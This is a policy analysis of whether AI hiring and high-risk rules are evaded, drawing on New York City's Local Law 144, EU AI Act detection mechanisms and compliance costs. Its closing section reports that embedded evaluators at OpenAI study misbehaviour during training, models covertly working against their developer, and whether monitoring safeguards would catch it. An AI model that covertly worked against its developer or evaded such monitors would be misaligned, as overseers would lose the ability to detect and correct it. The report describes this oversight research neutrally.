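The case for wider coverage is stronger if organisations use legal definitions to stay outside the rules, and weaker if covering more systems is expensive. The EU's high-risk duties and Colorado's new law have not yet taken effect, so nobody can measure how companies respond to them. Most of the evidence on avoidance comes from New York City, which has regulated hiring tools since July 2023.

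### New York City's test for hiring tools

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* allows an employer to use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for a job or promotion only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website. It must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. Fines are at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

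A tool is covered only if the employer uses its score, ranking or other "simplified output" to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The city's final rule of April 2023 limits this phrase to three situations:

- the employer relies solely on the output;
- the employer gives the output more weight than any other criterion;
- the employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's judgement.

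Unlike the EU's definition of a high-risk system, this test does not depend on what the vendor says about its product. If the furniture retailer hired in New York, its office assistant could be covered. A manager who asks the assistant for the best five of forty CVs and never opens the rest has probably relied solely on its output to reject thirty-five people.

But the retailer could score applicants by a formula in which the assistant's rating counts for 30%, and an interview and a skills test count for 35% each. The rating no longer outweighs the other criteria, so the law would normally not cover the assistant, even though its rating could still decide who gets a job. The employer chooses the weights and does not have to report them. Two employers can therefore use the same tool in much the same way, while only one needs an audit.

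A weaker argument for exemption is that a person makes the final hiring decision. SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, reported in *New York City AI Law Is a Bust* (2024) that vendors and employers considered themselves exempt for this reason. The rule does not support the argument. It defines screening to include deciding who advances to the next stage, and its example requires an audit for a tool that only sorts CVs at the start.

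### A search of 391 employers

*Null Compliance* (2024), a study by researchers at Cornell University and the research institute Data & Society, describes the most systematic attempt to find the required audits. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites, LinkedIn pages and Indeed pages of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit and 12 had published a notice.

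These numbers are low, given that Fleischer-Black's *NYC AI Audit Law* cites studies suggesting that about 75% of large companies use such tools. But the researchers drew their sample mainly from firms that had hired Cornell graduates, plus large internship providers, so it was not typical of the city's employers and is weak evidence about shops, restaurants or warehouses. The students also did not apply for any jobs, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

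A missing audit has several possible explanations, and only some of them involve avoidance.

| Explanation given in *Null Compliance* | Is it avoidance? |
|---|---|
| The employer uses no covered tool | No |
| It uses one but has not heard of the law | No, though it may be breaking the law |
| It uses one and has decided that the law does not apply | Possibly, depending on its reasons |
| It is still looking for an auditor | No, unless the delay is deliberate |
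| It has an audit but keeps the results private | Yes, of the duty to publish |
| It sends notices by email or post | No |
| It has published the documents where they are hard to find | Possibly, if it hid them deliberately |

The researchers call this uncertainty "null compliance". Nobody outside a company knows whether it uses a covered tool, so an outsider can count the employers that comply but not those that fail to. The 373 employers without a published audit may all have obeyed the law, or many may have broken it.

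Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, emailed the employers to check the findings. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. One of the others said that it used such tools elsewhere but avoided using them for jobs in New York City in order to comply. The 23 replies show that employers used their freedom to interpret the law, but not how many of the 23 had a tool or had changed anything to stay outside the definition.

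There is better evidence that employers held back unfavourable results. An audit reports impact ratios, which compare how often a tool selects different groups. If a tool selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. In US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it.

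Such an employer has a clear motive to avoid publishing its results. The law sets no minimum ratio, so a poor result does not violate it, but a rejected applicant could use the published figure in a discrimination lawsuit. A lawsuit could cost far more than the city's fines, which *Null Compliance* puts at a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year. Widening the definition would not remove this motive unless lawmakers also changed what employers must publish or protected those that publish honestly.

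### Accounts from auditors and lawyers

The closest thing to direct evidence of avoidance comes from people who advised employers. Paul White, who audits workforce practices, told Fleischer-Black in September 2023 that several clients had put their audits aside after the final rule clarified how much weight an output must have for the law to apply. The clients said people were sufficiently involved in their decisions. James Sherer, a lawyer, had heard similar reasoning from other organisations.

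These clients had been preparing to comply and stopped when they read the definition, so the wording clearly affected what they did. It is less clear that they were evading anything. If recruiters did give other factors more weight, the city had chosen not to cover these employers, but if recruiters never looked at low-ranked applications, the employers were probably covered after all. Another lawyer, K.C. Halm, pointed out that a tool that cuts several hundred CVs to thirty for people to read has arguably made a decision by itself.

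A partner at a New York law firm told Law360 that employers can "sort of unilaterally opt out" by how they interpret the law. The lawyer Amanda Blair, quoted by SHRM, gives a related reason for not publishing: disclosing invites scrutiny, while waiting lets an employer first see how the city enforces the law.

Jey Kumarasamy, a lawyer, saw companies discuss whether to stop using AI on candidates in New York City, but did not know whether any had done so. A year later, Michael Schulman of Morrison Foerster said that clients had given up AI tools they were already using, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). Giving up a tool is a different kind of avoidance from rewriting a job description or a scoring formula, because an employer that no longer uses the tool exposes nobody to its errors.

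All these accounts are second-hand, and none names an employer or gives a number that could be checked. They also concern specialised hiring software, and none describes an employer that moved its screening to a general assistant because the assistant seemed to be outside the law.

### The state comptroller's audit

A regulator that can demand records could find out much more than students using a web browser. The New York State Comptroller examined how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025, and called its enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools never reached the department. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and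 Schmidt, reports that one test caller was told to complain to the employer.

The department reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, in areas such as audit quality, auditor independence and how the results were posted. So the lack of enforcement is poor evidence that employers were complying.

The comptroller's review is not evidence of widespread avoidance either, because all 32 companies it checked had published audits and so had already accepted that the law applied to them. A company that used a tool secretly, or had decided its tool was outside the definition, would not have been in the group.

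The low number of complaints is equally uninformative. The city told Columbia News Service in September 2024 that it had received none, but an applicant who gets no notice has no reason to suspect that a tool was used. In its response to the comptroller, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It agreed to adopt ten of the thirteen recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint or to study why complaints were so rare.

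Sources disagree about whether the department could look for violations on its own initiative. *Null Compliance* states that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, while the comptroller concluded that proactive enforcement was allowed but rarely used. Timko and Schmidt, who report the comptroller's conclusion, work for a firm that sells bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the department has since gained a larger budget, more staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who favours more aggressive enforcement. If the department starts asking employers for their scoring formulas, it could produce the missing evidence.

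### How far general assistants already do listed work

Staff can also gradually start using a general-purpose model for listed purposes without meaning to avoid a law. Developers can see some of this use, and two of them published usage studies in 2025.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified more than a million conversations from consumer accounts. About 10% of messages asked for tutoring or teaching, and just under 6% concerned health, fitness or personal care. These are large shares in sensitive fields, but helping a student with algebra is not a listed use, because it involves no grading or admissions decision. The study also excluded business accounts, where employers would be most likely to use the model to rank applicants.

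Anthropic's *How educators use Claude* (2025) comes closer to the legal categories. It analysed about 74,000 conversations from accounts with higher-education email addresses and found that 7% concerned assessing students' work. In nearly half of those, the user handed most of the task to the model. Annex III lists the evaluation of learning outcomes, so a general assistant was already doing listed work. It is harder to say how often, because the 7% is a share of conversations that Anthropic had already identified as educators' tasks, an AI model classified them, and the data cannot show whether a grade went on anyone's record.

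In employment, 65% of the 1,342 American managers surveyed in 2025 by Resume Builder, a careers website, said they used AI at work. Of those, 94% used it in decisions about the people they managed, which is about six in ten of the whole sample. Most of them used it for decisions on promotions and raises, and about half relied mainly on ChatGPT. Resume Builder has a commercial interest in attention-grabbing results, and a manager who asked an assistant to polish a performance review might have counted that as using AI in a decision. The true share could be much lower, though even then the practice could affect many workers.

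None of these sources examined why people chose a general assistant. There appears to be no direct evidence of an organisation deliberately repurposing one to escape a law. The usage data fit the personnel manager who wanted to save time at least as well as they fit a company that planned to avoid legal obligations.

### Providers' policies on listed uses

Bertuzzi commented, without naming any providers, that some were excluding high-risk uses to limit their exposure. The published policies of three large providers only partly support this, because they mostly regulate how customers may carry out sensitive work rather than exclude it.

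OpenAI's usage policies, revised in October 2025, prohibit automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review. These areas include employment, education, credit, insurance, migration and law enforcement, so they overlap heavily with Annex III. Google's December 2024 policy on prohibited uses of generative AI also prohibits automated decisions that seriously harm people's rights in fields such as employment and finance, unless a human supervises them. Anthropic's September 2025 policy requires review by a qualified professional and disclosure that AI was involved in several such fields, but only for consumer-facing products.

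The retailer's manager could read the assistant's shortlist, consider it and invite all five people without obviously breaking the first two policies. The European Commission disregards human involvement when it decides whether a use is listed, so the wording of these policies would not be the clear exclusion that paragraph 12 calls for. A provider that banned ranking applicants altogether would lose customers who find it useful.

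### The record of off-label prescribing

Medicine has much longer experience with products that regulators approve for one purpose and professionals use for another. Regulators approve a drug for particular conditions, based on evidence from trials. Doctors may lawfully prescribe it for other conditions, which is called off-label use, but the manufacturer generally may not promote it for those conditions.

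*Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford, 2006) estimated that 21% of American prescriptions for 160 widely used drugs in 2001 were off-label, and that about 73% of those had little or no scientific support. Doctors were seldom trying to escape drug regulation. Sometimes no approved drug existed for the patient's condition, and a manufacturer has little reason to pay for new trials of a drug that doctors already prescribe.

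In *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events in an Adult Population*, Eguale, Buckeridge and colleagues (2016) followed about 46,000 patients in Quebec whose doctors recorded the reason for each prescription. Nearly 12% of the prescriptions were off-label. After adjustment for differences between patients, side effects serious enough for the doctor to stop or change the drug were 44% more frequent for off-label use than for approved use. The excess was concentrated in off-label uses without strong evidence, and the rate for those with strong evidence was close to that for approved use.

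The study was observational, so unmeasured differences between patients may explain part of the result. Still, it suggests that going beyond the approved purpose is most harmful when nobody has tested the new use. A personnel manager who repurposes an AI office assistant is usually putting it to an untested use, with fewer safeguards than a doctor has. The doctor is trained and licensed, can be sued for malpractice, and in Quebec had recorded the reason for the prescription. Most employers keep no comparable record of why someone used an AI assistant. The comparison supports testing and record-keeping for new uses more than it supports a ban on them. The 21% figure does not measure how often people repurpose AI.

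### What wider coverage would cost

In its main cost estimate, published with the AI Act proposal in April 2021, the European Commission assumed that an average high-risk system was worth about €170,000.

| Who pays | For what | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Meeting the requirements | €6,000 to €7,000 per system |
| Provider | Verifying that the system meets them | €3,000 to €7,500 per system |
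| Deployer | Human oversight | €5,000 to €8,000 a year |

The provider's total cost is 5% to 9% of the system's value, assuming that companies already do much of the required work as good practice. For a company that did none of it, the cost would be about €29,000, or 17% of the system's value, according to the study behind the estimate, led by the Brussels think tank CEPS. A company without a quality management system would also need to spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up, and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. These costs are largely fixed, and small developers cannot spread them over many products as large ones can.

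The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the proposal, estimated a far higher cost in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021). It calculated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years, and that a small company with one high-risk system could pay up to €400,000. Researchers at CEPS objected that the Center had misused their 17% figure, which applied only to companies that did not yet meet any of the requirements. The objection is fair, but quality management does have fixed costs, and for a small company these account for most of the difference.

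Neither estimate can be used to answer the question in paragraph 12. Both predate chat assistants and the final text of the Act, and both are for a system with a known purpose, not an assistant that needs different tests for each listed use. If ten listed uses cost ten times the Commission's figure for meeting the requirements, the total would be €60,000 to €70,000, which is trivial for the largest developers. That total is probably too low, because the developer would have to test the assistant across many countries, languages and kinds of employer.

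Customers might notice the cost more. Suppose the retailer pays €20 a month for each of its fifty subscriptions, or €12,000 a year. If the whole assistant became a high-risk system, human oversight would add €5,000 to €8,000 a year by the Commission's estimate, an increase of 42% to 67%. The retailer might have to pay this even if its staff used the assistant only to summarise minutes. Limiting the deployer's duties to listed uses would avoid most of that expense, but someone would then have to know when a listed use had begun.

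New York's experience suggests that employers may give up useful tools, a cost these estimates leave out. Schulman's clients worried that without AI they would overlook candidates from outside their usual networks, since firms in fields such as private equity have often recruited through alumni associations and word of mouth. They may be right, but nobody has measured whether this happens. An employer that goes back to reading CVs by hand does not need a bias audit under the city's law, so its impact ratios stay unpublished.

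## Whether a change of use can be detected

Article 25 may make the furniture retailer a provider as soon as the personnel manager ranks applicants, but nobody can enforce a provider's duties against the retailer until somebody discovers the new use. The same is true of any rule that limits a customer's duties to listed uses.

### What each party can see

The model provider can see the most conversations. If it runs the model on its own servers, it receives every request, including one where a manager submits forty CVs and asks which five are best. It can't see what the manager does with the answer. If customers reach the model through another company's cloud service, the provider may not see the requests either.

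A software firm that builds a hiring tool on a general-purpose model knows what the tool is for, because it wrote the prompt and the sales page. It knows less about how customers adapt the tool. An employer might, for example, start uploading staff appraisals to decide on promotions.

Only the deployer can connect a ranking with a decision, since it knows which jobs it advertised and whom it rejected. But in the retailer's case, it may be that only one manager knows this and the owner knows nothing about it.

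A rejected applicant sees a job advertisement and an email. An authority can demand much more once it knows whom to ask, but it starts with brochures, terms of service, register entries and any complaints it receives.

### Searching usage logs

A provider can study conversations without its staff reading them. Typically, an AI model briefly describes each conversation, leaving out identifying details, a program groups similar descriptions, and staff see only groups above a minimum size. Anthropic used such a tool for its 2025 study of educators.

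This method could show that many customers rank job applicants, which would help an authority decide where to focus. It would not identify the retailer, because it hides individual customers by design. It would also miss conversations that the provider has promised to delete immediately, as some business contracts require.

To find the retailer, the provider would have to check each request automatically and flag the account. Errors are a serious problem here, because most conversations have nothing to do with hiring. Suppose an assistant handles a million conversations a day and 1,000 of them rank job applicants. A classifier catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

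- correct flags: 0.9 × 1,000 = 900
- false flags: 0.01 × 999,000 = 9,990

Only about 8% of the flagged conversations would be about ranking applicants. The provider could reduce the false positives by flagging only accounts that repeat the pattern, but it would then miss a manager who ranks applicants once a year.

The EU AI Act does not require the provider of an ordinary assistant to look for listed uses. Lawmakers went further for intimate images. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) includes abuse detection among the safeguards against such images. For providers that keep control of a system through a platform or web interface, the safeguards can also include ways to track and report misuse, in compliance with privacy law. Lawmakers could write a similar rule for hiring, but false positives would make it harder to apply.

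### Identity checks and declared uses

Software firms usually reach a model through a programming interface, which lets their programs send it requests. Before granting access, the provider can verify a firm's identity and require it to state what it is building. The provider can then compare the firm's traffic with that statement. If a firm has declared a translation service but sends thousands of CVs with the same instruction to score them, the provider can easily find the mismatch.

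Such checks work best for products with a fixed purpose and many users. They are less useful in the retailer's case, because it bought fifty ordinary subscriptions and could truthfully have declared "office work". A declaration also goes out of date when a firm adds a feature. If the firm resells its access, the provider has identified only the reseller.

### The register of claimed exemptions

Article 49 requires providers to register most Annex III systems, including those exempt under Article 6(3), in the EU database before putting them on the market. Public authorities must also register their use of high-risk systems, but private employers generally don't have to.

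The European Parliament and Council kept registration for exempted systems in the 2026 amendment, calling it "crucial" for market surveillance and public accountability, but shortened the form. Providers no longer have to summarise why their system is not high-risk or list the member states where they sell it. They must still name the system, describe its intended purpose and state which exemption condition they rely on. An authority can therefore see that a firm claims its system performs a "preparatory task" in recruitment, but has to request the full assessment to learn the firm's reasoning.

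An authority that doubts the claim can use Article 80. According to the text on ai-act-law.eu, it needs "sufficient reason" to consider the system high-risk. It then evaluates the system against the exemption conditions and the Commission's guidelines. If it finds the system high-risk, it must require the provider, without undue delay, to bring the system into compliance.

According to the *Article 80* page of the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, the authority then informs the Commission and the other member states if the system is in use outside the authority's own country. A provider that doesn't comply faces fines and provisional measures, which can include taking the system off the market. The authority can also use the database to choose which systems to check, without waiting for a complaint. Article 80(7), reproduced on the compliance site myctrl.tools as *Article 80.7*, adds fines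 for deliberately circumventing the rules.

Suppose a firm registers a tool that converts CVs into a standard format, but the tool also lists the strongest applicants first. An official who reads the entry could open a trial account, discover the ranking and start the procedure within days. EU product-surveillance law allows officials to obtain samples under a cover identity.

Article 80 is much less useful against a general assistant. By its wording, it applies to a system that the provider classified as not high-risk under Article 6(3), but a company whose documents exclude every listed use has not claimed an exemption under that provision. An authority would have to use its general powers and argue either that the assistant was high-risk all along or that a customer had changed its purpose. One of these powers is in Article 83, which treats a missing registration as formal non-compliance.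 If the problem persists, the authority must restrict or prohibit the system, or have it withdrawn or recalled.

### Monitoring plans and incident reports

Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to keep collecting and analysing data on how the system performs after sale. The provider sets out its method in a post-market monitoring plan. The 2026 amendment removed the Commission's power to impose a binding template for the plan. The Commission is instead to issue guidance that includes a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the Annex III duties start.

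Such monitoring could reveal a change from one listed use to another. The provider of a tool for ranking shop-floor applicants might notice that a customer had begun to upload attendance records, and ask why. But the provider of an assistant that is not high-risk needs no monitoring plan, so Article 72 does not help detect the change that matters most here, from an unlisted use to a listed one.

Serious-incident reports under Article 73 have the same limit, since the duty to report falls on providers of high-risk systems. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so discriminatory rankings could qualify. The provider must report once it has established that its system caused the breach, or probably did, and normally within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident. But bias is hard to see in a single shortlist and usually becomes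 visible only when someone compares many decisions.

Providers now report to the AI Office about the systems it supervises. The Office passes the information to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. The applicants may live in a different country. The amendment does not expressly require the Office to inform the authority there, although the Office must cooperate with national authorities generally.

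### Notice to the people affected

A deployer of a high-risk Annex III system must tell people when it uses the system to make, or help make, decisions about them. Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before using such a system at work. The Act lets anyone who suspects an infringement complain to a market surveillance authority, so thousands of applicants who receive these notices could complain.

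The retailer's applicants would receive no such notice, because the manager doesn't think of the office assistant as a high-risk system. They might still find out through data protection law, which lets anyone ask an organisation for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. The organisation must normally answer within one month, or three if the request is complex. The answer should include what the assistant wrote about the applicant if it has saved the conversation, but the applicant may learn nothing if the manager has deleted it.

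Colleagues are another source of information. A human resources employee who sees a manager paste forty CVs into a general-purpose model knows more about that use than any authority does, and EU whistleblower law protects people who report breaches of the AI Act.

### The AI Office's powers under Article 75

Under the 2026 amendment, the AI Office alone supervises the office assistant, because its maker also developed the model. The exceptions are AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, and certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions. The AI Office also supervises AI systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines.

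The new Articles 75a to 75d set out what the AI Office can do:

- request information, either informally or by a binding decision;
- order a company to give access to its system and explain how it works;
- order a company to keep data and documents it might otherwise delete;
- inspect premises in the EU, copy records and question staff;
- fine a company, and add daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover until it complies.

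The AI Office can use many of these powers on its own initiative or after a complaint, even before it opens a formal investigation. It could ask the maker of a popular assistant how often customers use it to rank job applicants, and the answer could tell it more than inspecting many individual shops would. If the company replied that it had never counted, the AI Office could order it to keep the relevant records and give access to the system, but someone would still have to count those uses.

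The AI Office's powers cover providers, and deployers only if they are also the provider or belong to the same group. Ordinary customers remain under national supervision. The AI Office can therefore obtain the assistant's logs, while a national authority inspects the retailer's recruitment files. If the retailer becomes a provider under Article 25, a very literal reading might bring it under the AI Office, since it would then be both deployer and provider of a system that the model's developer built. The better reading is that the national authority stays responsible, because the system's provider and the model's provider are now different companies.

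A national authority that suspects the assistant's maker can ask the AI Office to assess the matter, giving the facts and its reasons. The AI Office then has up to four months to say whether it will act. An older provision, Article 75(2), also requires national authorities to cooperate with the AI Office if they suspect that a general-purpose system that can be used for a high-risk purpose breaks the rules.

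### A retailer starts ranking applicants

Suppose the furniture retailer's manager first uses the assistant to rank applicants on 3 January 2028, a month after the Annex III duties begin. The assistant's documents exclude hiring, so it was not high-risk when the retailer bought it. On 1 February the manager rejects thirty-five people.

| Instrument | When someone could first notice | What might prevent it |
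|---|---|---|
| Automatic check of each request by the provider | The same day | The provider doesn't have to run one for hiring |
| Grouped study of usage logs | At the next study, perhaps months later | The results do not identify the retailer |
| Declared use | Not at all | The subscription required no declaration |
| EU register | Not at all | Neither company has registered anything |
| Post-market monitoring plan | Not at all | The assistant's maker does not need a plan |
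| Serious-incident report | Only after someone has found discrimination | The retailer does not know that it may be a provider |
| Data access request, then a complaint | About two months after the first ranking | The applicant must suspect something, and the record must still exist |
| Inspection | After the complaint | The authority may have more urgent cases |

If the provider looked, it would probably be the first to notice the change. It could warn the manager or suspend the account, but it has no duty to tell an authority, and the retailer might switch to another assistant.

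If the provider doesn't look for a change of use, detection depends largely on an unusually persistent applicant. Someone who requests their data on 1 February should have an answer by 1 March, or by 1 May if the retailer needs the extension. They can then complain to the national authority. The authority has no fixed deadline for finishing its inquiry, and it would still have to decide whether one manager's habit had changed the assistant's intended purpose.

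If the authority decides nobody changed the purpose, the high-risk duties never applied and only data protection and discrimination law apply. If it decides the retailer did, the retailer has been a provider since January without a registration, technical documentation or a conformity assessment. The retailer could hardly produce these for an assistant it didn't build, so it would almost certainly stop ranking applicants. It could also be fined for breaching a provider's duties. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and the lower figure applies to small companies, so if the retailer's turnover is €10 million, it could pay at most €300,000.

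The authority might also find that the assistant's maker had published a tutorial on shortlisting candidates, which would undermine the maker's exclusion of hiring. If the authority took a month to refer this to the AI Office, the Office's reply would be due by 1 August, or by 1 October if the retailer had used the extension. The authority would then know only whether the AI Office intended to act, seven to nine months after the first ranking.

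None of this gives the thirty-five applicants another interview. They would have to rely on discrimination law, perhaps with help from a national equality body. The amended Article 77 allows such a body to obtain documents through the market surveillance authority if it needs them for its work.

### Models that leave no provider log

Provider monitoring fails when a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone with a suitable computer can then run the model without sending requests to the developer. A cloud company that rents out the computer knows how much computing power the customer uses, but usually not for what purpose. Ranking CVs doesn't require the most capable model, so a software firm could build an adequate tool on a small model it had downloaded.

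Methods that depend on the product or its effects still work. The firm has to advertise its tool to sell it, an authority can test it, and applicants can complain. An employer that downloads a model for its own use is much harder to find, because it doesn't advertise the tool and no outside company has a record of the use. The use may be discoverable only through the employer's staff or applicants' access requests.

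A developer can improve the next version of a system or warn users, but it can't correct copies that people have already downloaded. Lawmakers took this into account in the ban on systems that generate intimate images. When people get around a system's safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the system, including as open source.

These limits also affect how strictly lawmakers can regulate monitoring by providers. If hosted assistants flagged every attempt to rank applicants, some employers would switch to a model on their own computers, where nobody would flag it. That is a reason to keep notices and inspections as well, but monitoring is still worth keeping because many managers would not go to the trouble of switching.

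### Reasons for a provider not to look

Businesses put contracts, medical files and legal advice into assistants, and many choose a provider because it promises not to read them. Under EU data protection law, a provider that handles a business customer's personal data may usually use it only on the customer's instructions. Searching that data for listed uses would serve a different purpose and need its own legal basis. To find one manager's CVs at a retailer with fifty users, the provider would also have to scan the other forty-nine users' conversations.

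A less intrusive system could count uses that the law lists without storing the text, and warn the customer when someone starts using the model to rank job applicants. The warning would reach the person who can stop that use, and no employee of the provider would need to read the text. But the system would not notify authorities or applicants, so it would do little about an employer that ignored the warning.

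A cautious lawyer might also advise a company not to track how customers use its product, because that knowledge can count against it. Under Colorado's law, a component maker can lose its exclusion by learning what its customers build. In the EU, a company that counted the customers using its assistant for recruiting would create a record that the AI Office could demand. If the company then added a button for uploading CVs, that record would make it hard to deny that it intended the assistant for hiring.

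Providers have less to gain from ignorance under the ban on intimate images, because they must take foreseeable misuse into account whether or not they have observed any, and must also correct misuse that they observe or that others report. For listed uses, lawmakers could take the milder approach of promising that a provider would not become liable merely because it had searched its logs and warned its customers. The protection would need to end if the provider then promoted or improved the use it had found. Otherwise a company could warn recruiters, keep their subscriptions and design features for them.

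### What outside evaluators may see

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside evaluators more access to their internal work, mainly to study the models rather than how customers use them.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's earlier announcement, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), says embedded evaluators can observe models during training, follow decisions about how the company builds and deploys them, and speak to employees. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should have access to or how they should report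 their findings.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require redactions. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR shared its main conclusions freely but reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was allowed to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

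OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes terms under which assessors may receive model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring records, depending on the assessment. The initial work concerns models "during training and internal use", meaning use by OpenAI itself.

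| Evaluator at OpenAI | Main subject |
|---|---|
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the systems that monitor models |
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and similar behaviour |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training |

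Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI. The team can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, the team can disclose that. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* stresses that the organisation's six weeks of access are not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can read transcripts from training and evaluation runs but cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI can also request redactions of other non-public information, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

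Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that it expected to deepen the relationships over time and that assessors could ask to speak to more people.

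Even broader access of this kind might not reveal the retailer. The announced subjects at OpenAI do not include what customers do with its products. METR might be able to see some usage data through its access at Anthropic, but its stated task is to assess the risks of building the models, so it has little reason to look for employers that rank applicants.

Publication would be difficult too. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes contract excerpts that treat information about the company's customers as confidential and require outside testers to get OpenAI's approval before publishing their work. Those terms applied to tests of models before release, not to the 2026 arrangements. But under similar terms, an evaluator who came across the retailer's forty CVs would need OpenAI's permission to tell the applicants or publish the retailer's name.
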